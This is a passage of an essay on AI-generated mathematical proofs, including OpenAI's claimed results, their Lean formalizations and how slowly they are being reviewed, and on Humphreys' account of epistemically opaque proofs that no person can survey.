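Mathematicians soon believed the theorem, mainly because the Lean code compiled, but they were slower to understand the 166-page paper. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it "on the human side".

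In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper. One estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the paper, but five in Lean. Another has a different bound in Lean, with a substantially different argument for it. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

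Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose into Lean, because resolving ambiguities in the prose can be even harder than telling which of Turing's machines get stuck. As with Turing's result, this doesn't rule out checking a particular translation. Lei and Ren give the written argument some independent support. They claim no original mathematics, but they rewrote the construction in more than 280 pages and simplified some steps.

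### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI judged the model's work worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. That figure isn't comparable with the success rates in FrontierMath Erdős, which counted only formally verified solutions.

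Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Mathematicians have to judge the rest by reading them. Proof checkers catch sign errors like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after publication. The error was in one manuscript that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

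Independent review has been slow. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

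OpenAI says that the average result took about three hours of computing by its ChatGPT Pro service, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, most of these results needed far fewer resources than the Navier–Stokes proof. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating the claim about single agents as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI published none of the prompts and summarized the model's reasoning for only ten families, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the model calculated examples before finding an argument.

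Later that month OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the limits of calculation. For a standard class of logical formulas with *n* basic statements, the hypothesis implies that, for some fixed positive *c*, the hardest cases take at least 2^(cn) steps with any method. If it is false, better methods can make *c* as small as one likes. Such methods need not be practical, and the number of steps could still grow very quickly. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, OpenAI's models formalized the disproof in Lean a day after finding it, and three specialists agreed to lead an independent review.

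### Is there a result that no person can survey?

Of these claims, OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory may come closest to a result accepted without understanding. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof establishes that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. It runs to 1,147 pages, and its Lean version to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on November 10 after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. OpenAI had not yet released it.

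Specialists could study the 1,147-page proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that view, the machine made up for a shortage of people willing and able to do very complicated mathematics.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof is a better candidate for something people could not establish, since reading it would take thousands of lifetimes. But Turing's clerk could check it in principle, and nobody has ruled out a short proof that people have missed. When mathematicians looked for a simpler proof of the four-color theorem, they cut the number of arrangements to check from nearly 2,000 to 633.

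Logicians can construct statements that have no short proof within a given formal system. One example is "This statement has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true. It can also be proved within the system by checking every possible shorter proof and finding that none works, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many for anyone to survey. People can still establish the result through the short argument above, which assumes that the system is reliable.

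In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that an account of scientific knowledge has to start from what people and their instruments can do together in practice, rather than what people can do in principle. He argues this because science already depends on processes that are epistemically opaque, meaning that a person doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. He compares computers to scientific instruments. A telescope extends human sight, while other instruments detect things that no human sense can, such as magnetic fields. Computers similarly extend people's mathematical abilities to problems they could never work through themselves.

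His account fits the Pythagorean proof well. People understand the question, the method and the rules a checker applies, and they have good reason to believe the answer, although nobody has followed the deductions that lead to it. Heule and his colleagues compressed the proof to 68 gigabytes, but reading even that much text at 240 words a minute would take about 90 years.
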